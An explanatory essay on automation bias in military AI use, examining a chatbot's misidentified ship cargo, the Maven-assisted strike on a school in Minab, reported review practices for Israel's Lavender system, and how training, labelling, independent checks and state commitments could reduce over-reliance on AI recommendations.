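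An analyst at Special Operations Command used a chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the error nearly led the US to intercept it, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The chatbot had combined public information with classified intercepts, and the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying. It was also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026).

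The analyst probably relied on the chatbot too much, but the published accounts don't show what the analyst checked. If the intercepts were ambiguous or the manifest was wrong, a careful analyst might have made the same mistake. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the answers. That makes over-trust a plausible explanation, but it is not evidence about this analyst.

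The officers who received the report made a different mistake. They apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced its main finding, so they relied on the report as a familiar kind of document written, as far as they knew, by a human analyst. A course on automation bias would not have helped them unless the report had been labeled as containing a chatbot's work. Even a label would be a weak safeguard if most reports soon carried the same one, as Skitka's students showed when the word "Verify" appeared on every instruction.

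A link from the claim about the cargo to the intercepts and the manifest would be more useful, because a reader could check the claim before sending aircraft. Readers also need to know whether two reports are independent. If one analyst's chatbot produces a false finding and another analyst's chatbot repeats it, a commander could mistake the second report for confirmation.

A closer look stopped the operation, which is a reason to require one before any action that could start a war. But officials checked only at the last moment, and the accounts don't explain what prompted them to. Schuler notes that different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. A false report that led to less dramatic action might never have received a second look, so this incident doesn't show how common such errors are.

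### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the same war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. At least 123 children died, according to a Bloomberg investigation (summarised in Erfan, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, 2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths in total (reported in EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

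Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, analyses satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI is an overstatement, because the officials cited over-reliance on AI as one of several factors.

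Other accounts identify a different main failure. Six months earlier, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign held people responsible. Investigators also found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that the military's systems did not exchange information, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

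These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but that person could still have relied too much on the system's recommendation. Outdated data could explain why the recommendation was wrong, and over-reliance could explain why nobody caught the error.

Whether training would have helped depends on what the reviewers could see. If they could open the note with one click, practice with outdated targets might have taught them to do so. If the note was in a system they couldn't search, a suspicious reviewer who checked Maven's recommendation against the same outdated images would have found that the two matched. That reviewer would have needed a recent image, or someone whose job was to know where civilians were.

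The Pentagon had been building up that kind of expertise. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that a programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of civilians and closer analysis of the risks before an attack, but that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, though they could not know whether it would have saved this school. Cutting the people who supply independent evidence is a separate failure from trusting a machine too much.

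### Adding more AI checks

After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software can compare thousands of targets with recent images and lists of schools, which is tedious work that tired people do badly. These checks could address the problem of old data.

How much a software check helps depends on where the software gets its information. Suppose a human reviewer catches 80% of wrong targets and so does the software. If their errors are independent, only 4% of wrong targets get past both. If both rely on the same outdated database, they may miss the same 20%, and the second check adds only reassurance. Reviewers may also look less carefully once they know software has already verified a target, and the two together could then catch fewer wrong targets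 than the reviewer would alone.

The military could concentrate human effort on targets with old records. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). If an analyst took one hour per strike to find and study a recent image, checking all of them would take 13,500 hours, or about six and a half years of full-time work for one person. If 5% of the strikes relied on old records, checking only those would take 675 hours. The one hour and the 5% are invented figures, but even 13,500 hours is a small amount of work for an organisation the size of the US military.

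Central Command could test the new procedure by adding known schools and hospitals to practice target lists, with records that wrongly describe them as military buildings. It would also have to measure how often staff reject real military targets. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the changes improved the checking or only added a step. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or less harmful. A rise in deaths doesn't prove that Maven caused it, because the wars and the rules for strikes have also changed.

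### How much review Lavender received

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. He based the report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said the army had approved the wide use of Lavender's lists after examining a sample and finding that the system was right about 90% of the time.

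The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine every target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts of review might both be partly true, since officers can approve targets in seconds even when written rules require careful review. But the accounts contradict each other about what Lavender did. To settle the matter, outsiders would need records of how long reviews took, what officers opened and how many targets they rejected.

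If Abraham's sources are right, it would be misleading to call the officers' behavior over-trust, because their commanders had accepted a known error rate and did not require them to check the evidence behind each name. Officers could approve names without believing that Lavender was always right. At 20 seconds each, they could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 errors, and checking someone's sex could not catch a civilian man mistaken for a militant.

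Better training would change little under such a rule, because an officer who had learned to spot errors would still need the time and authority to look for them. In the replica-system experiments, Israeli personnel preferred human analysts to AI, but this doesn't establish what happened, because officers may distrust a system and still follow orders to use it.

### What war adds

Errors in civilian work are usually accidents, but an enemy can cause them on purpose. A clean record of 300 cases helps the invoice clerk predict the system's performance on the next case only if that case is similar. An enemy who discovers that a system mistakes a certain decoy for a missile launcher can build hundreds of decoys. The system's reliability could then fall sharply without any change to its software. An enemy could also set off false alarms until a crew learned to ignore real ones, so training people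 to be more suspicious could help the enemy.

Feedback is often even scarcer than in civilian work. An army that kills someone on a target list may never learn whether he was a militant. If it counts him as one because he was on the list, its records will make the adviser look more accurate than it is. Killing one wrongly listed man in a ruined building might leave no sign of a mistake, whereas the Minab error was impossible to overlook because so many children died.

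Some time pressure is unavoidable. The Patriot crew had about a minute because a real missile would have hit them soon afterwards. But a school building does not move, and nobody's survival depended on approving a name on a list within 20 seconds. In these cases the pressure comes from how many targets commanders want and how quickly they want them, so an army can slow down for doubtful targets. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Livingstone (2026) saw Minab as a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Livingstone lists bad data, weakened oversight and compressed timelines as ways the human part of the system fails.

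A correct objection can have no effect when the person raising it is outranked. On the Vincennes, one officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, but others were telling the captain that it was attacking. A junior analyst who doubts a target may have to contradict both the software and a superior who has already approved its use. Practice with system failures should therefore include raising objections, and commanders should take part, because the person who spots the error often can't stop the strike.

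### What states have promised

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its capabilities and limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. It covers both weapons and systems that support decisions, so it includes advisers like Maven.

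The declaration sets no standard for this training. A state could comply by giving a short lecture, although the experiments on warnings give little reason to expect that a lecture would help much. Training also does not always reduce over-trust, since the Patriot crews' training had taught them to trust their system. A stronger commitment would require armed forces to test, with realistic cases, how often personnel accept wrong advice and reject right advice.

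At the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2023, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles that included measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The talks concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so any resulting agreement might not cover an adviser that only recommends targets, even if its operators approve nearly every recommendation.

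The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires realistic testing, training for operators and displays that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements are sensible for a system like Patriot, but they do not clearly apply to an analyst who asks a chatbot about a ship's cargo.

Armed forces reveal little about how they train people to use automated advisers. The public record shows that the US Army re-examined Patriot training and that the Navy developed team training after the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. It doesn't show whether Maven's users practise with wrong recommendations, how often they catch them, or whether anyone repeats the exercise after a software update. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy could exploit a list of the errors that crews tend to miss. But an armed force could publish how many people it tested, and how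 often they accepted wrong targets and rejected right ones, without revealing which kinds of error they missed.
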